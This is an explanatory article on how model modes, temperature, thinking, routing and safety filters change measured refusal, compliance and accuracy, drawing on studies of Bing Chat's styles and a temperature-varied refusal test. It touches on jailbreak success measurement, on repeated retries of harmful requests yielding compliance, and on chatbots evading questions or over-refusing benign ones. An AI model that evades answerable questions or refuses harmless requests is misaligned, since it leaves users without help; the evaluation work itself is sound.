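# How operating modes such as precise, balanced and creative change the measured behaviour of language models

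## What a mode sets, and how the setting reaches the answer

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies usually sell a model with modes, which are named bundles of settings that a user or developer can select. Microsoft's chatbot once had Creative, Balanced and Precise styles, and other products offer a switch for Thinking or a scale of effort from low to high. Anyone who tests a model's ability or safety also has to run it in some mode. Testers often use the default mode, which a user gets without choosing, and then publish the score under the model's name alone.

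ChatGPT's slider can change both which model answers and how much reasoning it generates first. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026, GPT-6 Sol answers at Instant, and also at Medium, High and Extra High, where it generates more reasoning before answering. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, answers at Pro. If a user asks how a certain pesticide poisons people and gets a refusal at Instant but a page of toxicology at Pro, it would be incorrect to report simply that ChatGPT refuses or that it answers.

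What the user has in hand is two draws from two probability distributions, each of the form

P(answer | question, configuration)

where the bar means "given". The configuration is everything fixed before the question arrives: model version, system prompt, decoding, thinking, tools and filters. One answer generated for one item (a test question or prompt) in one configuration is a run. The compliance rate, the share of runs in which the model does what a harmful request asks, is an average over runs and items, and it belongs to the configuration that produced them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, make the same correction to the notation of jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Researchers usually treat the success rate of an attack as a function of the model and the attack, ASR(m, a).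 Park and colleagues write ASR(m, a, s), where s is the state that instructions and earlier conversation have put the model in, and the usual test becomes the special case in which s is the plain default. They count decoding and runtime settings separately from s; a configuration includes all of them.

A setting can shift the average of such a distribution or change how widely runs scatter around it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on an item as s = x + ε, where x is the average over infinitely many runs and ε is the chance deviation of a single run. With a yes-or-no label, the average and the scatter are partly linked, since an item the model always refuses has no scatter and one it refuses half the time has the most. It still helps to ask whether each layer only shifts the average or also varies by itself from run to run.

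### The layers, in the order in which they act

The choice of model comes first, and the user does not always make it. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an Auto function that lets ChatGPT switch from Instant to Thinking when the software detects a more complex question, and adds that many users found this routing opaque. Usage limits can also change the model. On one of its Pro plans, OpenAI moves users who exhaust their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, so a long test conducted through the app could change models halfway. Choosing a fixed model mainly moves the average, while a router adds spread if it sends the same item to different models on different runs. If a share w of runs goes to a model with compliance probability p₁ and the rest to a model with p₂, the item's average is wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂, which does not describe either model alone.

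A mode's name is a poor guide to what the mode sets. In August 2026, OpenAI began using one model for both Instant and the deeper settings for paying users, so moving up the slider changed only the amount of thinking (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). By late October, GPT-6 Sol was replacing that model for many of those users, but the Instant label stayed the same.

A mode can also set the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. The model computes every token of the answer from a context that includes these instructions, so changing them mainly shifts its average behaviour. A fixed prompt is convenient to study because it stays the same between runs. Park and colleagues changed only the system prompt and kept the decoding settings constant, so that they could attribute differences in attack success to the prompt.

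Retrieved and retained context, which includes search results, files, memories of earlier conversations and tool output, is harder to control. It affects both the average and the spread of measured behaviour. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, point out that when this material changes, the second run is not a repeat of the first, even if the visible request is identical. For example, a web page may have new text, or a database row a new value. No model setting can prevent this, so they propose freezing the retrieved material and replaying it.

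Thinking is text that the model generates to reason before its final answer. The final answer then depends on that text as it depends on any other context. Writing t for one possible chain of reasoning,

P(answer | question) = Σₜ P(t | question) × P(answer | question, t)

with the configuration held fixed. More thinking can move the average, because it puts considerations into the context that would otherwise be absent. It also opens a second source of spread, because each run draws its own t, and two chains of reasoning may end in different verdicts on the same request. Not every model permits a clean comparison with thinking off. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, documentation for Amazon's cloud service, lists several Claude models, among them Claude Fable 5.1, on which a developer can alter the reasoning effort but cannot disable thinking. Nor does a mode with a quick-sounding name exclude it: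 the software developer Simon Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.1 Instant thinks before some answers and not before others.

Decoding turns the model's scores into tokens. Temperature applies at this stage, and explaining its effects on average and spread requires the arithmetic in the next part.

Filters are the last layer, although some act early. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, describes safety classifiers that can decline a request before any output or stop an answer midway. The developer can then have another Claude model answer the same request, which changes the first layer. After that, the service may send later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour, so a test with several turns could start by measuring one model and continue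 by measuring another. A filter mainly changes the average result, by replacing answers with refusals or with another model's answers, and it adds some spread when it checks output that differs between runs. The average can also change while the model stays the same, because the filter's rules can change. Anthropic, for example, has rewritten the rules of the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 to let more benign uses through.

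### Temperature, worked for a refusal

At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, and the temperature T divides them first:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low T widens the gaps between the scores and concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, while a high T narrows the gaps and flattens the distribution. Microsoft's *Model selection and temperature settings* describes a 2024 product in which users set the temperature with a slider, from deterministic answers at 0 to creativity at 1. A designer can also make a mode creative with a system prompt, so the name Creative alone does not show that a mode is the same model at a higher temperature.

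Take the simplest case, in which the next token decides between refusing and complying and no other token matters. The formula then reduces to

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp((z_refuse − z_comply) / T))

If refusal leads by 2 logits, the exponent is 4 at T = 0.5, 2 at T = 1 and 1 at T = 2, and the chance of complying comes to 1.8%, 11.9% and 26.9%. Now reverse the logits, so that compliance leads by 2. The same temperatures give 98.2%, 88.1% and 73.1%. Raising the temperature has made the model safer on this item, if safety means fewer compliant answers. The total for a test therefore depends on the mixture of items in it:

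| Temperature | Refusal leads by 2 | Compliance leads by 2 | Total, 90% of items lean to refusal | Total, half and half | Total, 90% of items lean to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 11.4% | 50% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 19.5% | 50% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 31.5% | 50% | 68.5% |

In the half-and-half test, the total stays the same even though the probability on every item has changed. Unchanged totals across temperatures are therefore weak evidence that temperature has no effect.

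In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) had nine models answer multiple-choice exam questions, ten times per question at each temperature. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, accuracy hardly changed, but the wording of the answers varied more. Two of the ten subject exams did show statistically significant differences. On those two, accuracy on individual problems shifted between temperatures, while the average over all problems stayed about the same.

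The two-option formula fails at high temperatures. Under it, compliance approaches 50% as T grows and never falls back. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a flat distribution over all of them yields nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a useful answer. In Renze and Guven's experiment, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly above T = 1 and reached zero around 1.6. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, plotted success against temperature for each question, typically with 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures for four models. They found that when a model gets a question right under the most deterministic setting, its probability of success starts at 1 and declines as the temperature rises. When it gets the question wrong under that setting, the probability starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls. Their questions tested coding,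 mathematics and theory of mind, so expecting the same shapes for harmful requests is an extrapolation, but it seems a fair one because working instructions for something dangerous also have to be coherent.

An experiment that varies the temperature may find no effect because the setting never reached the model. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature and that the service silently ignores one if a developer sends it.

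Two other decoding settings, top-k and top-p, remove the least probable tokens before one is drawn. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. These settings interact with temperature. Suppose top-p is 0.8 and refusal is ahead of compliance by 2 logits. At T = 1, refusal has a probability of 88.1%, which is enough to meet the threshold alone, so compliance is removed. At T = 2, refusal reaches only 73.1%, so compliance stays in the set, with a 26.9% chance of being drawn.

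At temperature 0 the formula would require division by zero, so software usually treats this setting as a special case and always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Although this removes the random draw, the same prompt may still give different text on real hardware. Computers round as they add, so the last digit of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that on fast processors this order depends on the shape of the calculation, which in turn depends on which other requests the server is handling in the same batch. A difference in the last digit matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. It can then change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word. Willison quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which holds that varying server load, and therefore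 varying batch size, is the main reason the same request does not reliably give the same output.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors, batch sizes and models and found that numerical noise hardly affected probabilities near 0 or 1 but had a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the same holds for the tokens that determine whether a model refuses, the labels hardest to reproduce are those for requests the model only just refuses. A flip is a change in one item's label between runs or configurations, such as from refuse to comply. Some flips at temperature 0 may be caused by other users' requests to the same server.

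### What the evaluator sees

Suppose a model has an average compliance rate of 10% on a test of 100 harmful requests in each of two modes. In the first mode, it always complies with the same ten requests and never with the others. In the second, it has a 10% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. The averages are the same, but the risk from persistent misuse differs because compliance is spread differently across the requests. A user who tries each request ten times would get at least one compliant answer to ten requests in the first mode and to about 65 in the second (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

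Evaluators often remove the spread by testing at temperature 0, but this can change the average. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and gives an example with true-or-false questions that the model answers in a single token. At T = 1, the model's chance of being right ranges evenly from one third to 1 across the questions, so its average score is two thirds. At T = 0, the model always gives the likelier answer, which rounds each chance to 0 or 1. Three quarters of the questions have a chance above one half, so the score rises to three quarters. The same rounding can hide risk. If the chance of compliance ranges evenly from 0 to 40% across a set of harmful requests, the compliance rate is 20% at T = 1 and zero at T = 0. Miller makes an exception for evaluators who want to study the model at the lower temperature, which would include those testing a product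 that runs at 0.

Labelling can also change the score. A grader, the person or model that labels each answer, may respond to style or length as well as content. Suppose the true compliance rate is 10% in both modes, and the grader recognises every compliant answer but mistakes a share f of the refusals for compliance. The measured rate is then 0.10 + 0.90f. If one mode produces curt refusals, with f = 2%, and the other produces long, explanatory ones, with f = 10%, the measured rates will be 11.8% and 19%, and a reader will wrongly conclude that the second mode is riskier. Format can affect the score even when grading is mechanical. Renze and Guven found that 39% of the answers of one small model, Llama 2 7B, were in the wrong format, and its accuracy was no better than guessing. That score reflects both the model's knowledge and its ability to follow the answer format.

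A filter can confuse the results in the same way. Anthropic's classifiers decline attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, among other categories of request. A scratchpad section in the system prompt or a field named "reasoning" in the requested output may trigger such a refusal. Some evaluators ask for such a field to help them grade, so their test items may come back as over-refusals (refusals of harmless requests) because of the output format. Anthropic explains that filters on the consumer product also check memory, search results and files, so text that the user never typed may cause a block. The developers' interface at least allows evaluators to tell these cases apart, because the response marks a classifier's refusal, usually with the policy category, and names the model that answered. Evaluators have to record those fields during the test, since the text of the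 answer may not include that information.

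## Microsoft's Creative, Balanced and Precise styles in two studies

In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with Microsoft's search engine. From March, users could choose whether the chatbot answered in a Creative, Balanced or Precise style, and late in the year Microsoft renamed it Copilot. One group of researchers put the same questions to all three styles. Another audited only Balanced, the default, and Microsoft responded by recommending Precise. Both groups collected their answers in the summer and early autumn of 2023, so each group's results help interpret the other's.

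### What lay beneath the three names

Microsoft first presented the styles as tones of chat. Precise would give shorter answers that kept closer to search results, Creative would give longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced would fall in between. By 1 March the selector had reached 90% of users, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft: Bing Chat tone selectors now available to 90% of users* (2023). The on-screen text, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023), described Precise as factual and concise and Creative as original and imaginative. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, advised people to use Balanced for search and other common tasks and Creative for writing something new. He recommended Precise for the most factual answers with the least conjecture, so a user with a medical question would reasonably have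 chosen it.

The evidence on what each style contained comes mainly from Parakhin's short posts on Twitter. On 1 March, he listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc." (OnMSFT, 2023). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is fine-tuning that uses people's ratings of answers. On 21 August, he added that Creative and Precise ran entirely on GPT-4, while Balanced combined several models, including GPT-4. The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes* reports this second post and notes that Microsoft also used its own Turing language models in Bing.

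If both of Parakhin's posts were still accurate that summer, switching from Creative to Precise changed the model's fine-tuning and system prompt, and switching to Balanced also changed which models produced the answer. Parakhin did not explain how Balanced combined its models. It may have sent different questions to different models or divided the work on a single answer. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, wrote that Balanced used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, but the Parakhin post it quotes does not mention GPT-3.5. Neither of his posts on the make-up of the styles gives a temperature, although his "etc." could include one.

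Microsoft kept changing the styles without renaming them. On 25 September 2023 Parakhin announced that the company had finished rolling out a "pretty big update" to Precise, which improved its answers but added no features, according to TechRadar's *Some users will find Microsoft's Bing AI chatbot is suddenly a lot more helpful*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft: Bing Chat Precise Mode Now Better* (2023) adds that Precise still used GPT-4, so the improvement came from something Microsoft had built on top of the model. In February 2024 the company was testing a new base model for Copilot. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Copilot (Bing Chat) Upgrade Named Deucalion Being Tested* (2024) reports that this came to light after a user noticed that Balanced was giving better and longer answers, one of them better than Creative's.

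The selector disappeared in stages. In July 2024, a business customer reported in *Conversation Styles Missing* (BrittneyRobertson, 2024) that it had vanished from the paid Copilot for Microsoft 365. According to a reply in the same thread, Microsoft's support staff said the company wanted to spare users the "cognitive overhead of model selection" and let Copilot choose the right model. That wording fits Parakhin's account, in which a style was partly a choice of model. Microsoft redesigned the consumer version on 1 October 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *All you need to know about Microsoft's newest Copilot upgrades* (2024), and Windows Central quotes a user who complained afterwards that people could no longer switch between the styles.

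### The same questions about supplements in all three styles

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot whether dietary supplements work against common diseases. They took the 30 supplements with the largest market share in Japan, including turmeric, garlic and royal jelly, and paired each with cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and hypertension. This gave 180 questions of the form "Is turmeric effective against cancer?" Between July and September 2023, they asked each question once in each style, in Japanese, and collected 540 answers.

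Two physicians judged the evidence for each pair from reports by Japan's National Institute of Health and Nutrition and labelled the supplement effective, uncertain or ineffective. They also sorted the chatbot's answers into these three classes. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.70, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An answer counted as accurate if its class matched that of the evidence. The last two rows of this table are not in the article but follow from its other figures.

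| Out of 180 answers in each style | Creative | Balanced | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 53 (29.4%) | 86 (47.8%) | 81 (45.0%) |
| "Uncertain" | 85 (47.2%) | 54 (30.0%) | 55 (30.6%) |
| "Ineffective" | 42 (23.3%) | 40 (22.2%) | 44 (24.4%) |
| Accurate | 65 (36.1%) | 57 (31.7%) | 57 (31.7%) |
| Wrongly "effective" | 50–53 | 83–86 | 78–81 |
| Wrong in another way | 62–65 | 37–40 | 42–45 |

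Creative was the most cautious of the three styles. It was much less likely than Balanced (P < .001) or Precise (P = .002) to say that a supplement works, and more likely to call the evidence uncertain. Balanced and Precise hardly differed.

Almost all of those endorsements were false. The physicians found only three of the 180 pairs effective (turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for hypertension), so each style could have made at most three correct endorsements. At least 50 of Creative's 53 were therefore wrong, compared with at least 83 of Balanced's 86 and 78 of Precise's 81. False endorsements made up roughly two thirds of all errors in Balanced and Precise but fewer than half in Creative. Most of Creative's other errors confused "uncertain" with "ineffective", which is a milder mistake for a reader considering a treatment because neither answer endorses it.

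Accuracy hides this because it counts every mismatch equally. Creative made 115 errors and the other two styles made 123 each, a difference that Liu and colleagues found was not significant (P = .59). However, the rate of false claims of effectiveness was about 28% in Creative and above 43% in both other styles.

The accuracy figures are also too low to show much about the styles. The three styles scored between 31.7% and 36.1%, and picking one of the three classes at random would be right a third of the time on average. Of the pairs, 177 were either uncertain or ineffective, so at least 89 must share one of those labels, and always giving that label would score at least 49%. When a system does this badly, a change of style can move many answers from one wrong class to another without much effect on the score.

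The figures also do not show that the styles were equally accurate. Creative's lead over Balanced is 8 questions in 180, or 4.4 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval for a difference between two independent proportions runs from about 5 points in Balanced's favour to 14 points in Creative's. The endorsement gap between Creative and Balanced is 18 points, with a corresponding interval of about 8 to 28 points, so it is hard to attribute to chance, though its size is uncertain.

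Liu and colleagues compared the styles with z tests, which treat the answers as independent samples even though each style received the same questions. A paired test such as McNemar's would use only the questions that one style got right and the other got wrong. If there are n such questions and Creative got 8 more of them right, the test statistic without a small-sample correction is 8/√n, which exceeds the conventional threshold of 1.96 only if n is 16 or less. The difference would therefore be significant only if the styles were both right or both wrong on at least 164 of the 180 questions. This seems unlikely, because Creative gave a different label to at least 33 of the questions that Balanced answered with "effective".

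Creative's tendency to endorse fewer supplements also varied with the disease. On diabetes it endorsed 4 of the 30 supplements, while Balanced endorsed 15 and Precise 12. On constipation the figures were 10, 21 and 17. The three styles were close on joint pain, at 9, 10 and 10, and on hypertension Creative endorsed 19, compared with 16 for Balanced and 20 for Precise. A test of only joint pain and hypertension would have missed the tendency. Balanced and Precise had the same total accuracy, but their accuracy differed by disease. Precise gave more accurate answers than Balanced on constipation (9 against 3) and fewer on hypertension (5 against 11).

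### How far the design supports a comparison of styles

One run per question in each style is enough to estimate an average over 180 questions, and the ordinary statistical tests already allow for the chance variation of single runs. But the label for any one question may change between runs in the same style, so a single run is too little to support a claim about that question. The election audit repeated questions within a single style, and its results suggest that such changes were common. The researchers asked Balanced 27 times in German who would be elected as the new member of Switzerland's government in 2023, and judged 11 answers accurate, 3 evasive and 13 wrong.

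The number of independent answers is also unclear. Liu and colleagues write in one passage that they opened a new session for every question, and in another that they started a new conversation only after finishing the questions on one supplement. Under the second procedure, the answer about cancer would have been part of the context when the chatbot answered about diabetes. This might have made the six answers on each supplement resemble one another, in which case the tests would underestimate the uncertainty.

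The article also states that all three styles used the same underlying model and search results, citing product guides from a university help desk and another outside organisation. Parakhin's post of 21 August, in the middle of the collection period, contradicts this for Balanced, and his post of 1 March contradicts it on fine-tuning. The measured percentages are unaffected, but the explanation for them is affected because the study compared three products that differed in several ways at once.

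According to Parakhin, Balanced and Precise ran on different sets of models, yet they gave almost the same mixture of answers. Creative and Precise both ran on GPT-4, but their endorsement rates differed by 16 points. The base model is therefore a poor predictor here. Something else must explain the difference between Creative and Precise, perhaps the fine-tuning, the system prompt, the decoding or the way each style used search results. Liu and colleagues classified all 3,081 links in the answers and found that 73% led to sources they considered unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated health sites. They reported only a combined count for the three styles, so it does not show whether Precise repeated more claims from such sites than Creative did.

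They suggest that Creative scored better because of a higher temperature, which might let the model reason past common but false claims. They cite a news article about the launch of the styles and did not measure the temperature themselves. The accuracy advantage they are trying to explain may also not exist. The shift from "effective" to "uncertain" is a clearer finding, but a system prompt that asked for fuller and more exploratory answers could also have produced it.

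Such a prompt could have influenced the physicians as well as the chatbot. Liu and colleagues describe a typical answer as a direct verdict, then details about the supplement, then a summary that often weakened the verdict by saying, for example, that effects vary from person to person. Microsoft said that Creative wrote longer answers. If longer answers contained more of these qualifications, the physicians may have classed more of Creative's answers as uncertain even where the opening verdict was the same. The physicians were not told which style produced each answer, but they could see how long it was. Counting the opening verdicts separately would have shown whether Creative changed its verdict or only qualified it more.

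The update to Precise makes it unclear which version the third column of the table describes. Microsoft finished the rollout on 25 September, and Liu and colleagues collected answers until some point that month, but they do not give dates for each style. If they finished collecting the Precise answers in July, the figures would describe a version that Microsoft replaced soon afterwards. If they collected some of those answers late in September, the column could average two versions. Readers could have checked this if the study had recorded a date with every answer.

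### An election audit in the default style

*Generative AI and elections* (2023), by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European organisations that investigate algorithms, examined the chatbot's answers to questions about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse in October 2023. With advice from political scientists and journalists, the organisations wrote 3,515 prompts about how to vote, candidates, polls and the parties' proposals. They submitted prompts through automated browsers with Swiss and German internet addresses, but checks against automated access interrupted the collection so often that they could use only 867 prompts, many of them repeatedly. Between 21 August and 2 October they collected 5,759 question-and-answer pairs, all in Balanced because they left the default unchanged.

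Thirteen coders labelled 1,374 of these answers. They found factual errors in 420 (30.6%), evasion in 538 (39.2%) and neither in 416 (30.3%). The errors included wrong election dates, retired candidates and invented scandals. In Hesse, the chatbot often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' leading candidate more than a year after he had left politics. The coders counted refusals, changes of subject and objections to the question as evasion, along with any answer, even an accurate one, that came with a warning that the information might be incomplete.

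Among the 836 answers that the coders did not class as evasive, half were wrong. The two rates need to stand side by side, because a system can lower its share of errors by evading more questions, without becoming any more reliable when it does answer. The audit contains an example of this in its comparison of languages:

| Language of the question | Answers | Evasive | Wrong | Wrong among those not evasive |
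|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| French | 323 | 58% | 24% | 56% |
| German | 792 | 35% | 37% | 57% |

The chatbot gave a smaller share of answers with errors in French than in German. When evasive answers are excluded, the error rates in the two languages are almost equal, and only English is clearly better. The prompts differed between the languages because the team used French only in Switzerland, so the table does not isolate the effect of language. Evasive answers can also distort a comparison of styles. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics call Precise the more restricted setting, and a low error rate in Precise could come from better answers or from fewer answers.

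Repeated tests also showed that one correct answer did not mean the next would be correct. The team asked 13 times in German which candidates were standing in Hesse and received a correct answer about a fifth of the time, although the correct information was available from the start. On 24 August, three days after a wrong answer, they received a correct one, but a week later the answer again gave outdated names, different from the earlier ones. Random sampling can cause this variation, and so can a router, if Balanced used one. The team also saw different versions of the interface on different visits, which they attributed to a gradual rollout and to trials on different groups of users, so the configuration may have changed between runs without their knowledge.

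### The dispute over which style to test

When AlgorithmWatch shared its early results, Microsoft replied that it was improving the service and offered another mode for more precise answers. The statement published by AlgorithmWatch calls this mode "Exact", apparently a translation of the German label for Precise. According to the final report, Microsoft recommended Precise for questions on sensitive topics. The Decoder's *Microsoft "unable or unwilling" to fix Bing Chat misinformation issues, says AlgorithmWatch* (2023) similarly noted that Precise ran entirely on GPT-4 and that the models in Balanced reportedly made up more false information, but it named no source for that comparison.

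AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics replied that the homepage still opened in Balanced, so ordinary users probably encountered that style most often. They had also seen the interface suggest asking for a summary of the top news without advising users to change the style first. Microsoft's recommendation could protect only voters who knew about the style selector and considered their question sensitive.

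Neither side published error rates for Precise on the election questions, so it is unknown whether following Microsoft's advice to use it would have helped. In the supplement study, the nearest available comparison, Balanced and Precise were equally accurate, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. That result does not support the idea that Precise was generally more reliable. However, the election questions covered a different subject and were in different languages. Microsoft had also just updated Precise when it made the recommendation in October, so voters who followed it would have used a newer version than the one that gave most, or perhaps all, of the supplement answers.

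In November 2023, Parakhin estimated that "maybe 60-70% of the people" used Balanced and about 15% each used Creative and Precise, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023). He said Balanced was popular because it was fast and was the default.

Let b be the share of election questions that people asked in Balanced, e the error rate there and r the average error rate in the other two styles. The overall error rate is then

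be + (1 − b)r

and it can never be lower than be, which is its value if the other styles make no errors at all. Suppose people spread their election questions over the styles as they spread their other use. With e = 30.6% and b between 60% and 70%, the minimum is between 18% and 21% of all answers. Rounding the error rate up to a third, as the summary of the audit does, gives 20% to 23%. Even if Precise and Creative had been perfect, roughly one election answer in five would have been wrong.

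Improving the Precise style could not have lowered the overall error rate much while so few people used it. Suppose all three styles had an error rate of 30.6%, 15% of questions were asked in Precise, and Microsoft then halved the error rate in that style. The overall rate would fall by 2.3 points, to 28.3%. Halving the rate in Balanced instead would lower the overall rate by 9 to 11 points. Making Precise the default for election questions could have had a similar effect, if Precise was more accurate.

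The minimum of one in five depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Parakhin gave shares of people, and those who chose Creative or Precise may have asked more questions each than those who kept the default. People may also have chosen Precise more often for questions about an election than for recipes. The coded answers are not a random sample of answers to voters' questions, because researchers wrote the prompts and ran some of them every day. If only 40% of real election questions went to Balanced, the minimum would fall to 12%. That would still be a serious error rate for dates and candidates, but establishing the exact figure would require better usage data than Parakhin's estimate, which he qualified with "maybe".

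Microsoft also changed the chatbot's answers while the style setting stayed the same. In November the researchers reran the prompts they had shared with the company, at least twice each, and added 14 it had not seen. The chatbot now gave polling figures more accurately and correctly described a scandal about a Bavarian politician's antisemitic leaflet. In the earlier round it had recommended extremist Telegram channels as sources on the Swiss election. It now refused that request with the same English sentence each time, although the question was in German, which suggests a filter. It still invented corruption scandals in two of three attempts and matched Swiss candidates to the wrong cantons. The samples are small, but they suggest that the 30.6% describes Balanced as it was between late August and early October, and that the rate for particular topics changed within weeks.

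### Tests that chose a single style

Other researchers had to pick a style when they compared Microsoft's chatbot with its competitors, and their results then circulated under the product's name. *Efficacy of AI Chats to Determine an Emergency* (Zúñiga Salazar, Zúñiga and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Bing Chat in July 2023 on 176 questions from an online medical forum, in which people asked whether they needed emergency care. Bing Chat was always set to Precise. It recognised 61 of the 75 cases that the researchers considered emergencies and 27 of the 101 that they considered non-emergencies. It reached no verdict on 46 questions, compared with 47 for Bard and 40 for ChatGPT. The chatbots did not differ significantly in recognising either kind of case.

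In the emergency study, the choice of Precise may have mattered more than the choice of chatbot. In the supplement study, Creative gave "uncertain" answers 16.6 percentage points more often than Precise. A gap of that size would move 29 of the 176 emergency questions into the undecided class, while the largest difference between the three chatbots was 7 questions. It is unknown whether the gap would carry over from supplements to emergencies, but running Bing Chat a second time in Creative would have tested this with little extra work.

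Gwon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Generative AI for Scientific Literature Searches for Systematic Reviews*, also used Bing only in Precise style. They asked ChatGPT and Bing for clinical trials of treatments for Peyronie disease, which causes curvature of the penis, and compared the results with a published review that had included 24 trials. Bing listed 48 studies, of which 19 were relevant and had fully correct references. ChatGPT listed 1,287, and only 7 met that standard. Bing had the newer GPT-4 and could search the web, whereas this version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 with training data from before 2021. Precise may also have widened the gap, since Microsoft had designed it to give short answers that kept close to search results. The number of questions differed too, because Bing limited each session to 20. Since the study did not test Creative or Balanced, it cannot show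 how much of Bing's advantage would have remained in those styles.

Of the three groups, only Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, cited a style's behaviour as a reason for their choice. They gave five chatbots a teamwork test of 12 situations and asked for the best and worst of four possible actions in each. They used Balanced for Copilot partly because Precise tended not to choose a single option and partly to keep all the chatbots in their default settings. Over ten runs, Copilot averaged 17.5 on a scale from −24 to 24, significantly above the mean of 14.2 for 276 applicants for pilot training.

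Precise's reluctance is surprising because in the supplement study it took a definite position more often than Creative did. The two studies used different tasks and languages, the tests were about a year apart, and Microsoft had tested a new base model in the meantime. A tester could not have used the mode's name or the earlier result to predict how cautious Precise would be.

By leaving out Precise, the researchers also left out refusals to choose, which affect the score. A correct choice earns a point, choosing the opposite of the right action loses one, and a refusal earns nothing. If Precise had declined a quarter of the choices and otherwise performed as Balanced did, its average would have been about 13.1, below the human mean. The researchers found that whenever a chatbot in the test failed to choose, a reminder to pick one best and one worst option was enough. They could therefore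 have scored Precise before and after the reminder, to measure how well it chose separately from how often it refused.

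## Refusal tests repeated at different temperatures

Microsoft's styles changed several settings at once. Testers can run an open model on their own hardware and repeat a question with only the temperature changed. Larsen (2026) did this with 876 harmful requests in *The Instability of Safety*, a single-author preprint that first appeared in December 2025. He tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) at each temperature. This gave 20 answers per request from each model, and 70,080 in total. A grading model labelled each answer as a refusal, as partial (limited help with caveats or warnings) or as compliance.

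### The stability index

Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of runs that carry the most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

where N is the number of runs. One request for copyrighted content produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones, so its index is 11/20 = 0.55. A request with the same label in all 20 runs has an index of 1, and Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

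The index measures consistency, not safety, so a request that the model complied with every time would score a perfect 1. If the copyright request had produced 7 partial answers and 11 compliant ones, its index would still be 0.55, but its compliance rate would be 55% instead of 35%.

Across all 20 runs, between 18% and 28% of requests flipped at least once, depending on the model. Larsen also calculated the flip rate separately for the five runs at each temperature:

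| Requests with at least one flip | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The mean index fell from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1. The drop looks small because most requests received five identical labels at every temperature. Among the requests that did flip, the index averaged about 0.7 at both T = 0 and T = 1, which corresponds to one or two of the five runs producing a different label. A higher temperature made more requests flip, but the labels for a typical flipping request did not split more evenly.

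Flip rates are comparable only between tests with the same number of runs. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time and otherwise complies, the chance of seeing a flip is 23% in five runs and 64% in 20. Some of the difference between the last column and the others therefore comes from the extra runs and would appear even if temperature had no effect.

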